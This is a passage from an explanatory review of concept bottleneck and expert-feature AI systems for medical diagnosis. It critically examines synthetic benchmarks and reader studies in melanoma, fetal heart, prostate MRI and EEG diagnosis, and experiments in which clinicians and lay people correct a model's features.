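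On skin datasets without an artificial shortcut, KnoBo was less accurate than the ordinary network, averaging 78.1% compared with 84.3%. On X-rays without one, it was more accurate, at 73.1% compared with 70.2%. Whether KnoBo is worth using despite its lower accuracy on skin images depends on how likely a serious shortcut is. A complete reversal is much harsher than what usually happens when a system moves to a new hospital, where an old cue is more likely to disappear than to reverse.

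### Synthetic benchmarks

With real images, researchers rarely know the true rule that links features to diagnosis, so they can't easily tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided this problem by inventing the task. Their models sort cartoon robots into two types, and the researchers set the rule that links type to body parts such as the shape of the head and feet. An ordinary network classified 88% of robots correctly. A bottleneck model with exactly the right features classified 84.5% correctly, and 92.0% after software corrected all its feature values.

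The result changed when the feature list was slightly wrong. The training robots had only six of the ten possible foot shapes, and the team gave the model those six as separate features, as a human annotator might have done. Even after software had corrected every feature, the model was right for only 77% of robots with a new kind of foot, compared with 92% of the others. No listed feature could describe the new feet, so there was nothing to correct. The team also tested three designs that pass extra image information to the predictor, but none beat the ordinary network, even with every listed feature corrected. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a new form of a disease whose signs were not on the list.

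Features did worse when an image-text model supplied the training labels. The bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when software replaced every feature score with its reference value. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the displayed findings, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The predictor had been relying on the exact scores, as in the example where the diagnosis changes from mole to melanoma when a dermatologist agrees with the display. The same thing happened on two real datasets. A developer can run this check on any bottleneck model without new labels or images.

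A second benchmark, in which models check completed Sudoku grids for mistakes, shows how small errors add up. A grid is valid only if all 27 rules hold, and each rule is one feature. Lowering the image resolution reduced each detector's accuracy by only a few points, but it raised the share of grids with at least one wrong feature from a quarter to more than half. The share that the bottleneck could judge on its own at 99% accuracy fell from 79.8% to 58.8%. The bottleneck still did far better than an ordinary network, which stayed below 5% at both resolutions. A diagnosis that requires many findings at once could become less reliable in the same way when a hospital buys a different scanner.

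The robot results also show a risk in using medical knowledge to restrict the predictor. KnoBo's training nudges each weight towards the sign that a language model predicts, so that a finding associated with disease raises the score. This improved its results when the cues were reversed. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but wrong sign on the feature "has knees". The restricted model ignored knees, which made it more accurate at first because the detector could not recognise them. But knees were also the feature that most often needed correcting, so with the restriction, correcting every feature gained only one or two points instead of about eight. A developer who looked only at accuracy before corrections would have kept the restriction.

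Very few people took part in any of these tests. Two medical students rated samples of KnoBo's features highly for relevance to diagnosis (at least 3.67 out of 4 on average) but lower for how easily they could be verified on an image (2.70 to 3.33). The students did not use the system to diagnose anyone. Tonmoy and colleagues call for a study of whether better-located features help radiologists review a case. Such features may not help, because leakage is invisible on the display. A clinician might trust a leaking model as much as a clean one and catch the same share of errors in each.

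Simulated users are a poor substitute for real clinicians. Skirzyński and colleagues' simulated expert gave the right answer 80% of the time for every robot body part, regardless of what the model displayed. A real clinician sees the model's findings, may accept one because it fits the diagnosis, and probably finds some features much harder than others. Uneven difficulty alone can matter a great deal. A language model that corrected the robots' features was also right about 80% of the time, but its mistakes were concentrated on the knees. With the simulated expert, the bottleneck achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, compared with 11% with the language model.

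## Reader studies with clinicians

Reader studies replace simulated users with clinicians, who diagnose a fixed set of cases under different kinds of support. What such a study can show about expert features depends on its comparison group. Suppose clinicians are right in 60% of cases on their own, 70% when a system shows them its diagnosis, and 72% when it also shows expert features. A study that compares the full system with no AI will report a gain of 12 points, although the features contributed only 2 of them:

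gain over no AI = gain from the AI's diagnosis + further gain from the features

To isolate the features' contribution, researchers have to compare the full system with AI that gives only a diagnosis. Two studies of melanoma did so. Studies of fetal hearts, prostate scans and brain recordings tested clinicians with an explained system and without any AI, so their larger gains are weaker evidence of the features' effect. Any kind of test with clinicians is rare. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) examined 93 papers from 2023 on AI for diagnosing melanoma and found only three that compared dermatologists with and without AI.

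### A melanoma system that lists its criteria

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles (nevi) using named criteria (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). Ten of the criteria indicate melanoma, including grey patterns, white lines, and black dots near the lesion's edge. Others, such as a single pattern in a single colour, indicate a nevus.

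To create the training data, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. They knew each lesion's biopsy result, chose the criteria that explained it, and outlined where each one appeared. Like the pathologists who labelled tissue for GleasonXAI, they were justifying an answer they already had. One dermatologist annotated every image, and at least one other annotated each lesion. Chanda and colleagues kept every criterion that any annotator chose.

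The network estimates whether each criterion is present, and a fixed rule then gives the diagnosis: melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria, otherwise nevus. The displayed criteria therefore determine the result, as in a strict bottleneck. Training minimised

L = L_C + 10 L_A

where L_C is the penalty for wrong criteria and L_A is the penalty for looking in the wrong place. To calculate L_A, the software drew a Grad-CAM heatmap for each criterion and measured its overlap with the dermatologists' outline. On the test images the system's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained without the annotations. The heatmaps were on average 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4 times for the ordinary network.

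Clinicians see each criterion as a short text, with an outline around the region that most influenced it. Dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected the usual coloured heatmaps because the colours hid the lesion. The text also shows the system's certainty, with "strong evidence" if a criterion's estimated probability, corrected for overconfidence, is above 0.7, and "some evidence" otherwise.

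### Three rounds with the same lesions

The 116 clinicians who finished the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 15 images, 14 of different lesions and one repeat. In the first round they worked alone, and also chose criteria from the system's list and outlined them on the image. In the second they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw the criteria for it. At least two weeks passed between rounds. Chanda and colleagues did not tell the clinicians that the images and their order stayed the same.

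| | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With the diagnosis and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone clearly helped. Of the 109 clinicians with results for both rounds, 77 improved and 31 got worse. Adding the criteria raised balanced accuracy by another 0.9 points, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.34). With the criteria, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Without the diagnosis-only round, Chanda and colleagues could have attributed the whole seven-point gain to "explainable AI", even though about six points came from the diagnosis. Even with the criteria, the clinicians' accuracy remained well below the 81% that the system achieved on its own.

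### Where the extra trust came from

Clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the system's diagnosis from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that the criteria raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both statistically significant. But the mean ratings in the same paper rose by only roughly 3.5% each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The published percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, a method that gives increases more weight than decreases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (down 50%), the average change is a 25% increase, although the mean rating has not changed.

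Trust depended much more on whether the clinician and the system agreed than on the criteria. Average trust was 7.55 when they gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not. The criteria also increased agreement by 2.4 percentage points, which alone would account for about 0.07 of the 0.23-point rise in trust.

Clinicians' trust did not fall when the system had weak evidence, though it should if trust is to help them catch errors. With the criteria displayed, average trust was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one criterion and 6.96 when it had none. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses differed slightly, at 7.82 and 7.69 respectively, so they may have noticed the wording without treating it as a reason to doubt the system.

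Clinicians trusted the system only slightly more when its reasoning overlapped with their own. Chanda and colleagues compared the criteria each clinician had chosen when working alone with those the system displayed. When the clinician and the system gave the same diagnosis, the rank correlation between this overlap and trust was 0.087, so overlap explained less than 1% of the variation in trust ranks. The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi. The negative correlation may be due to the label "melanoma simulator", which means a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma. One annotator had chosen it for most nevi, so the system learned to give it as its most common reason for diagnosing a nevus, and many of the clinicians disagreed with that reason.

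The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of criteria with the Dice coefficient. If one dermatologist names three criteria and another names two, with one in common, the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average score was only 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the system. The system therefore differed from a typical clinician about as much as clinicians differed from each other, which is a more accurate description than Chanda and colleagues' "strong alignment". Given this much disagreement, a dermatologist who sees an unexpected criterion on the display learns little about whether the diagnosis is wrong.

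The figures for wrong advice matter most for safety but are the least certain. Clinicians overruled 37% of the system's errors when they saw only the diagnosis and 32% when they also saw the criteria. The 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement with wrong advice runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the criteria may have had no effect or may have caused clinicians to miss many more errors. The system was wrong in about 19% of cases, so each clinician saw only about three errors. A study with the same number of images would need about 380 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 4.8 points, by a rough calculation from the published interval.

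The averages also imply that agreement with correct advice rose only from about 80% to 82%. If both changes were real, the criteria would have made clinicians follow the system slightly more often whether it was right or wrong, as in the invented example of the clinician with 100 cases. Studies of automation bias test this more directly by deliberately giving wrong advice.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy also tended to gain more from the criteria, though the correlation was weak (0.2). The largest gains were among those who took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy. Those who rarely used a dermoscope had the highest accuracy when they saw the diagnosis alone, and the largest drop when the criteria were added. The criteria may have confused these beginners, who might not know what "polymorphous vessels" look like and so could not check whether the system had found them.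 The drop is only weak evidence of this, because a group that scores unusually well in one round will tend to score lower in the next, whatever the display.

### What the fixed order could explain

Every clinician saw the diagnosis first without the criteria and then with them, so any change between the two rounds could be due to the criteria, practice, tiredness, or growing used to the system.

Practice would tend to raise accuracy, since the clinicians were seeing the same lesions for the third time and had spent up to half an hour in the first round naming and outlining criteria from the same list. If practice helped at all, the criteria added less than 0.9 points and may even have reduced accuracy. The true benefit could be larger if the clinicians had become tired or careless by the third round.

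The increase in trust is harder to attribute to the criteria, because people may rate a system higher simply from having used it before. Trust was correlated with shared reasoning in the round that displayed the criteria (0.087) but not in the diagnosis-only round (−0.05, indistinguishable from zero), which suggests that the criteria had some effect. Familiarity alone would not make trust follow the criteria a clinician had picked months earlier. However, a correlation of 0.087 is too small to account for much of the increase.

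Researchers can deal with the problem by randomly assigning half of the clinicians to see the criteria before the plain diagnosis. They could also have a control group use the plain diagnosis twice to measure how much ratings change through repetition. Neither design would show which part of the display matters, because the final round added named criteria, outlines, statements of certainty and a tutorial video together. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute the effects only to the combination of explanations.

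### Tracking dermatologists' eyes

A second study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. They diagnosed the images first with only the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with the criteria as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the 76, 34 did better with the criteria, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The gain was 3.2 points in the webcam group and 2.3 in the group of 25 with the dedicated device, where it was not significant on its own.

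Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the different result. The dermatologists in the eye-tracking study only had to diagnose the lesions, whereas in the earlier study they also rated their confidence and trust for each image. The new system was also more accurate, with balanced accuracy of 86.5% on images similar to its training data, compared with 81% for the old one. Finally, it displayed only the criterion with the strongest evidence, while the old system listed every criterion it detected, including doubtful ones. A single finding is quicker to check than a list and more likely to be correct. This last explanation seems the most useful to developers, because they could test it by showing the same cases with one criterion or several.

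The two results may not conflict. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and the difference of 1.9 has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, estimated from the published P values, so both studies could have measured the same small benefit. Both studies also used a fixed order. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, but dermatologists can get better at a task with practice without remembering any particular image.

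The improvement made the system less transparent. The old network derived the diagnosis from the criteria, so it could learn only from annotated images. Chanda and colleagues gave the new one a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from images without annotations. As in MedCBR, the criteria and the diagnosis now come from parallel outputs, and correcting a criterion would not change the diagnosis. The study with a significant gain in accuracy therefore used the less faithful explanations, and the dermatologists were not helped by seeing the steps that led to the diagnosis.

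The eye-tracking data show when the dermatologists made more fixations, which are brief pauses of the gaze on one point. More fixations suggest more effort or uncertainty.

| Average fixations per image | Dermatologist and system agreed | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and criteria | 16.7 | 22.7 |

When dermatologists saw only the system's diagnosis, they made 38% more fixations in cases where they disagreed with it than in cases where they agreed. When they also saw the criteria, they made 36% more. The criteria gave them more to look at but barely changed the increase associated with disagreement. Disagreement may not have caused that increase, since a difficult lesion could lead to both. Fixation counts also can't show whether a dermatologist was checking the system's criterion or searching for a reason to reject it. When the system was wrong,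 Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rounds.

Experience did not predict who benefited in this study (correlation −0.08). Clinicians in the earlier study reported how often they used dermoscopy, while those in this one reported how many years they had worked as dermatologists. The two findings are compatible because someone can practise for 20 years and rarely use a dermoscope.

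### Charting the fetal heart

In a fetal heart scan, an examiner moves an ultrasound probe from the fetus's abdomen up towards its head and checks that each part of the heart and its vessels appears where it should. Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening*, built a system that turns this check into a chart. A detector searches each video frame for 18 anatomical parts, including the four chambers, the valves and the aorta. A second network compresses the results into two numbers, which give the position of a point on the chart. As the probe moves, the point traces a path. Frames that show all four chambers pull it towards one corner and frames that show the great vessels pull it towards another, so a normal scan encloses a large area. If the detector can't find a normal pulmonary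 artery, for instance, the path misses the vessels' corner and the area shrinks. The system converts the area into an abnormality score:

score = 1 − area of this path / largest area in the test set

Sakai and colleagues tested the system on 8 experts, 10 fellows and 9 residents. Each examiner judged 40 videos from 20 fetuses, half of them with heart defects, first without AI and then with the chart and the score. The table gives the average AUC. The system's own AUC was 0.861.

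| Examiners | Without AI | With chart and score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Fellows | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Residents | 0.616 | 0.748 |

The residents gained the most. They detected 69% of the abnormal videos with the system, up from 57%, and raised fewer false alarms. But they would have done even better by simply adopting the system's score. Sakai and colleagues conclude that examiners need experience to understand the explanations. Alternatively, the residents may not have known how far to rely on the score, since nobody had told them how accurate the system was.

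The study compared the system with no AI, so it can't show whether the chart helped. A resident who ignored the chart and followed the score would also have improved. The order was also fixed, so all the examiners had already judged the same videos once. The chart is only partly an expert feature, because the 18 parts have standard names but the two numbers that position the point do not. An examiner who sees a shrunken path must still return to the video to see what is missing.

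### Prostate scans and the value of speed

*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built to help radiologists diagnose prostate cancer on MRI scans. AuntMinnie reported that an earlier version finds a suspicious lesion, classifies it as cancer or benign, overlays a colour map on the scan and justifies the classification with PI-RADS features. Radiologists have a standard way to check such features. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, PI-RADS relies on T2-weighted MRI images for the inner transition zone of the prostate and diffusion-weighted images for the outer peripheral zone.

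The review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports that the system had an AUC of 0.89 and shortened reading time for non-experts by 58 seconds. The comparison was with reading without the system, so the time saved may come from the lesion detection, the classification or the PI-RADS features. The features could speed up reading by making checking easier or by making it seem unnecessary, so speed is also an ambiguous measure of how well an explanation works. Tobias Penzkofer, one of the developers, and colleagues suggest in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging that the features "may further help identify obvious misclassifications" by the system. To test that, researchers would have to count how many of the system's errors radiologists caught with and without the features.

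Prostate systems not built around such explanations have produced similar benefits over unaided reading. The urology review describes a study in which AI support raised radiologists' average AUC from 0.84 to 0.88 and cut reading time by 21%. *Next-Generation Advances in Prostate Cancer Imaging and Artificial Intelligence Applications* summarises another study, in which AI support raised average AUC from 0.882 to 0.916 across 360 examinations. If a developer adds PI-RADS features to a good detector, readers should therefore improve even if they never look at the features.

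Reader studies of breast ultrasound can have the same limitation. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, nine radiologists first judged the images without the system's output, then could revise their answers after seeing matched example images, the contribution of each match and a cancer risk score. Any change could be a response to the risk score alone.

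### Brain recordings and a comparison across studies

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In intensive care, doctors use it to look for seizures and for seizure-like patterns that can also harm the brain. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) adapted the prototype method from Barnett's mammogram work to this task in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*. The model compares a new recording with 45 stored examples and classifies it as a seizure, one of four seizure-like patterns, or "other". Thirty of the examples each represent a single class. The other 15 each represent a mixture of two, because many real recordings fall between classes.

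Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG specialists, each classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model and once without it. Their average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it. Unlike the melanoma and fetal-heart studies, this one randomised the order. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a preprint with almost the same title, lists the individual results. Accuracy with the model was on average 27 points higher for the five readers who started without it and 20 points higher for the three who started with it. Practice therefore can't explain the improvement, although eight readers are too few to measure its size precisely.

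The study again compared performance with the AI to performance with no AI. During the test, the screen showed one similar EEG from the stored examples and a bar chart of the model's probability for each class. For non-specialists who were right less than half the time, the bar chart alone could have produced most of the gain. The test also used recordings that experts had largely agreed on, so the model's advice may have been more reliable than it would be on an ordinary ward.

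Barnett and colleagues found that their model classified EEGs slightly better than a black-box network, with an average AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.89. This result compares only the two programs, because no reader used the black-box network. A Duke University news release, which Medical Xpress (2024) carried, reported that readers in their study outperformed people who had used a similar black-box algorithm "in a previous study". Different readers and recordings could account for that difference, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped.

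Like the mammogram prototypes, the matched EEGs are not strictly expert features, because a clinician must infer why the model treats two cases as alike. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions could explicitly include qualities such as the height of the waves and the spacing of their peaks. The team could then show half of the readers the bar chart alone and the other half the bar chart with named features, while keeping the random order. That would combine the random order of the EEG study with the comparison of explained and plain AI in the melanoma studies, which did not vary the order.

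## Experiments in which users correct the features

The clinicians in these reader studies could see the system's findings but could not change them. A concept bottleneck model lets clinicians change the findings, so they could correct mistakes they notice. This is the strongest claim for expert features, but it depends on clinicians spotting the wrong finding, knowing the right one and judging the recomputed diagnosis sensibly. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from experiments in which no person corrected anything.

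### Corrections made by software

Koh and colleagues replaced predicted knee features with radiologists' ratings and called the source of the ratings an "oracle". They took the gains as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but wrote that showing this would take careful studies with people. They also called their bird results optimistic, because real experts sometimes misidentify features.

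Later studies of medical images kept the oracle but often described it as a clinician. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a study of skin lesions, the simulated clinician replaces every predicted feature with its true value. In *NeRD* (2026), also on skin lesions, software corrected features only in cases where both the diagnosis and at least one feature were wrong. Making an average of 2.26 corrections per case across 73 such cases raised the model's overall accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%. The paper compares this to clinicians reviewing flagged, high-risk cases, but a clinician would not know in advance which diagnoses were wrong. The software also changed no features in correctly diagnosed cases, so it could not make those diagnoses wrong. Even so, most of the 73 diagnoses remained wrong. If those cases were nearly all of the model's errors,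 the gain amounts to about 20 corrected diagnoses.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes its test as an oracle analysis and calls for experiments with radiologists. Supplying the true feature values raised the model's AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for masses, so the maximum possible gain from user corrections varies greatly between tasks.

Correcting features can make a model's results worse, even when each correction is accurate. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how a brain tumour responds to treatment. Its results improved quickly when the most influential features were corrected first, but correcting more than two randomly chosen features made the results worse than making no corrections. The features depend on one another, so if a user corrects a tumour's measured size but not the percentage change calculated from the old size, the model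 receives contradictory findings.

Real users will also make some false corrections. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no feature right with probability m, a clinician gets it right with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the clinician is right is

h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

If the model is right about a feature 90% of the time and the clinician 80%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree about whether the feature is present in 26% of cases. The clinician will be right in 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%, of those disagreements, so a clinician who overrode the model every time would introduce more errors than they corrected. The clinician is more likely than the model to be right in a disagreement only if they are better at recognising that feature.

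An imperfect user may therefore do best by correcting very little. In the robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, the model with the right feature list was 84.5% accurate without corrections. Its accuracy rose to 88.6% when the simulated expert checked at most one uncertain feature per robot, but only to 86.0% when the expert checked every uncertain feature. Letting people say how sure they are doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), annotators tended to underestimate small probabilities and overestimate large ones, and their stated uncertainty helped the model on some features and harmed it on others.

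### Twelve clinicians and 93 corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, replaced the oracle with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed 10 photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw a bottleneck model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 features, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 to 1. Moving a slider immediately updated the model's diagnosis. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The model was right on 88% of its test images but on only 7 of the 10 in the study.

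Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders. They made 93 corrections across about 32 of the 120 diagnoses, and two of the clinicians made almost 60 of those corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 48 of the corrections as attempts to fix an error and 45 as exploration, such as moving a slider partway to see what would happen. Only 14 of the 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis.

| Clinician's diagnosis matched | Cases without corrections | Cases with corrections |
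|---|---|---|
| the model's original diagnosis | 81.8% | 65.6% |
| the original diagnosis or a corrected one | 81.8% | 78.1% |

Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted the model too much when they didn't use the sliders, since they agreed with it 82% of the time although it was right only 70% of the time. They also conclude that making corrections brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. But a clinician could agree with 7 of the 10 diagnoses by accepting all three errors and rejecting three correct answers, so an agreement rate near 70% doesn't show that clinicians relied on the model appropriately. Clinicians may also have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. The 78.1% is even less meaningful because, with only two possible diagnoses, any correction that flips the model's answer guarantees a match with either the original or the corrected answer.

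Clinicians who corrected features were right in 78.6% of cases, barely more than the 78.0% for those who never did. Both groups were more accurate than the model, but every clinician had both the AI and the features, so the experiment can't show whether displaying the features contributed to their higher accuracy.

The corrections usually maintained or improved the accuracy of the feature values, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues suspect that the clinicians corrected features to which the model gave little weight. Leakage could also be responsible, since a clinician's round numbers would erase any extra information in the exact scores.

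### Misplaced trust at the blackjack table

In an experiment from the same paper, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its features were facts about the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. The model was right 98.9% of the time for some players and 81.3% of the time for others. Within each group, some saw only the suggested move, some also saw the features, and some could adjust the features with sliders, with or without heatmaps. Of the 52 people with sliders, 23 used them.

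Displaying the features made players choose the best move more often (one-tailed P = 0.042), but making corrections had no significant effect overall. Among players who had sliders but no heatmaps, the direction of the difference depended on the model. With the less accurate model, players who made corrections chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who did not. With the accurate model, the figures were 83.8% and 86.6%. Players who saw the accurate model's features but had no sliders did better than both of these groups, at 91.0%.

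The agreement rates suggest how sliders could make a nearly perfect model less useful. When players with the accurate model and no heatmaps made corrections, their final move matched the model's original suggestion 78.6% of the time and its suggestion after the corrections 92.9% of the time. These figures come from only about 14 moves, but they fit the broader finding by Furby and colleagues that corrections raised agreement without a matching rise in accuracy. A user can change a correct feature until the model suggests the bad move they had in mind, then treat that suggestion as confirmation. A dermatologist who already believes a mole is harmless could likewise switch off suspicious findings until the model no longer diagnoses melanoma.

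### Emails and sparrows

Groups of 13 players or 12 clinicians are too small to detect modest effects. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 705 lay people recruited online. Each person classified 10 items with one of four levels of support: no AI, the model's answer alone, the answer with six features, or the answer with six features that the person could switch on and off. The model was right about eight of the 10 items. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

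In one study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, with features such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, with features such as "striped chest". Most people know what a fraudulent email looks like but have never had to identify a Le Conte's sparrow. But stripes are easier to agree on than tone, and two annotators agreed on 90% of the bird features, compared with 74% of the email features.

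| Accuracy | No AI | Answer alone | Answer and fixed features | Answer and correctable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, when the model was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

For the emails, all three kinds of AI support were better than no AI. For the birds, only the two displays with features were significantly better than no AI. Neither display was significantly better than showing the answer alone in either study.

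The most encouraging result for safety is that, on emails the model got wrong, people who saw fixed features classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer (P = 0.047). People without AI did about as well as those who saw fixed features, so the features seem to have offset the harm done by a wrong answer. Correctable features did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone.

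The benefit did not recur with the birds. On photographs the model got wrong, people who could correct the features were right 60% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for people without AI, 55% for those shown only the model's answer and 50% for those shown fixed features. The last three figures are inferred from the published averages, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Fixed features may have helped with birds mainly by persuading people to accept correct answers. The email and bird results both depend on very few items, since the model's errors came from a pool of six emails and four photographs.

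### Who made corrections, and when

Of the people who could correct features, 36% in the email study and 35% in the bird study never did. Participants changed wrongly detected features more often than correctly detected ones, at 22% compared with 9% for emails and 33% compared with 5% for birds. They still left two-thirds of the wrongly detected bird features unchanged, even though features such as stripes are easy to see.

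With birds, people were right 88% of the time on items where they made a correction and 79% on the others. With emails there was no such difference (82% and 83%). When Bogani and colleagues excluded everyone who had never made a correction, accuracy with correctable bird features rose from 83% to 86%. That was only just significantly better than the 79% for the answer alone (P = 0.049), and this comparison is their main evidence that correction improves on unexplained AI.

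This comparison sets the more engaged users of one display against all users of another. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think self-selection can't fully explain the result, because leaving out less engaged users produced no comparable improvement with emails. But in their supplementary tables, leaving those users out raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to no AI, by about a quarter with emails (from 1.65 to 2.04) and about a third with birds (from 1.98 to 2.69). Much of the apparent benefit of correcting bird features could therefore reflect who chose to do it.

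The bird model also had much more to gain from corrections than the email model. Correcting every feature perfectly would have raised the bird model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, but the email model's only from 92.3% to about 93% on its full test set. This small potential gain may explain the weak email results just as well as the vagueness of "operational tone" does.

Wrong features may also lead people to reject right answers. Bogani and colleagues explored this in the bird study by analyzing only the photographs that the model had classified correctly. With fixed features, the odds that a person would accept the correct answer fell by 28% for each wrongly detected feature. There was no such decline when people could correct the features. The difference between the two displays was statistically significant (P = 0.042), but the decline with fixed features was not significant by itself,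 and no photograph had more than two wrong features. If the effect is real, it matters for systems like the lung-nodule network that got four of five features wrong and still correctly called the nodule benign. A radiologist who saw the four wrong labels might reject that diagnosis, but might keep it if able to correct them.

The features did not make people trust the model more. Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly among the three AI displays in either study. When asked whether the system could outperform a novice, people who had made corrections gave lower ratings than people who saw only the answer. They had seen more of its mistakes, so some loss of trust was reasonable.

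### When correction should help in medicine

Bogani and colleagues conclude that correctable features are more likely to help when users find the task hard, when the features are easy to identify, and when users actively engage with them. The two studies can't show which of these conditions matters, because their tasks differed all at once in familiarity, in how clear the features were, and in how much correcting them could help. How much correction could help should also be a condition, since correcting features is pointless if the right features don't lead to the right diagnosis.

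Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, tested a model for diagnosing rare eye tumours with eight ophthalmologists, who saw its highest-ranked features and could adjust those features' scores. Average accuracy among the six trainees rose from 51.9% to 65.5%, while the two senior specialists stayed at 91.4%. This fits the idea that uncertain users benefit most. But the study compared using the model with using no AI, so the gain may have come from seeing the features rather than adjusting them. Trainees who used the model still performed far worse than it did, with an F1 score of 55% compared with its 91%, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

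Medical tasks rarely combine a hard diagnosis with easy features as clearly as the sparrow task did. Someone who has never heard of a Savannah sparrow can still see stripes, but a trainee who can't recognise melanoma may not recognise an atypical pigment network either. Experts can also disagree about features, as they did over Gleason descriptions and melanoma criteria. In Skirzyński and colleagues' survey of data for concept bottleneck models, four of the five medical datasets contain subjective features. One of the four is the skin dataset that Furby and colleagues used. When a feature is subjective, a clinician's correction may only replace one defensible opinion with another. Measurable features such as QRS width are much better suited to correction.

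Active use is probably the hardest condition to meet on a busy ward. Bogani and colleagues limited their displays to six features to avoid overloading people, and offered a bonus to the most accurate participants. Furby and colleagues showed 22 features, and five of their 12 clinicians never used a slider, though they had only 10 images to diagnose. At three seconds each, checking 22 features would take more than a minute per image.

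Software could reduce the work by pointing to the one or two features most worth checking. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that performance improved significantly when the features with the most uncertain predictions were corrected first, and the robot results suggest that a fallible user should stop early anyway. But this method would not flag a feature that the model had got wrong with high confidence, and a clinician who relied on the prompts might be less likely to notice the error than one who had no prompts.

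### From lay people to clinicians

Studies with lay participants are good for comparing displays. Bogani and colleagues could assign about 90 people to each level of support, which would be very difficult with dermatologists. They found that people overlook most wrong features, which is a warning for any design that depends on correction. But their results can't predict how much clinicians would gain, because clinicians make their own diagnoses, know the patient's history, and are responsible for the outcome. The birds in the study were also split evenly between two species, and the model was wrong about one in five, whereas most moles are harmless. A clinician whose system rarely errs has less reason to keep checking it.

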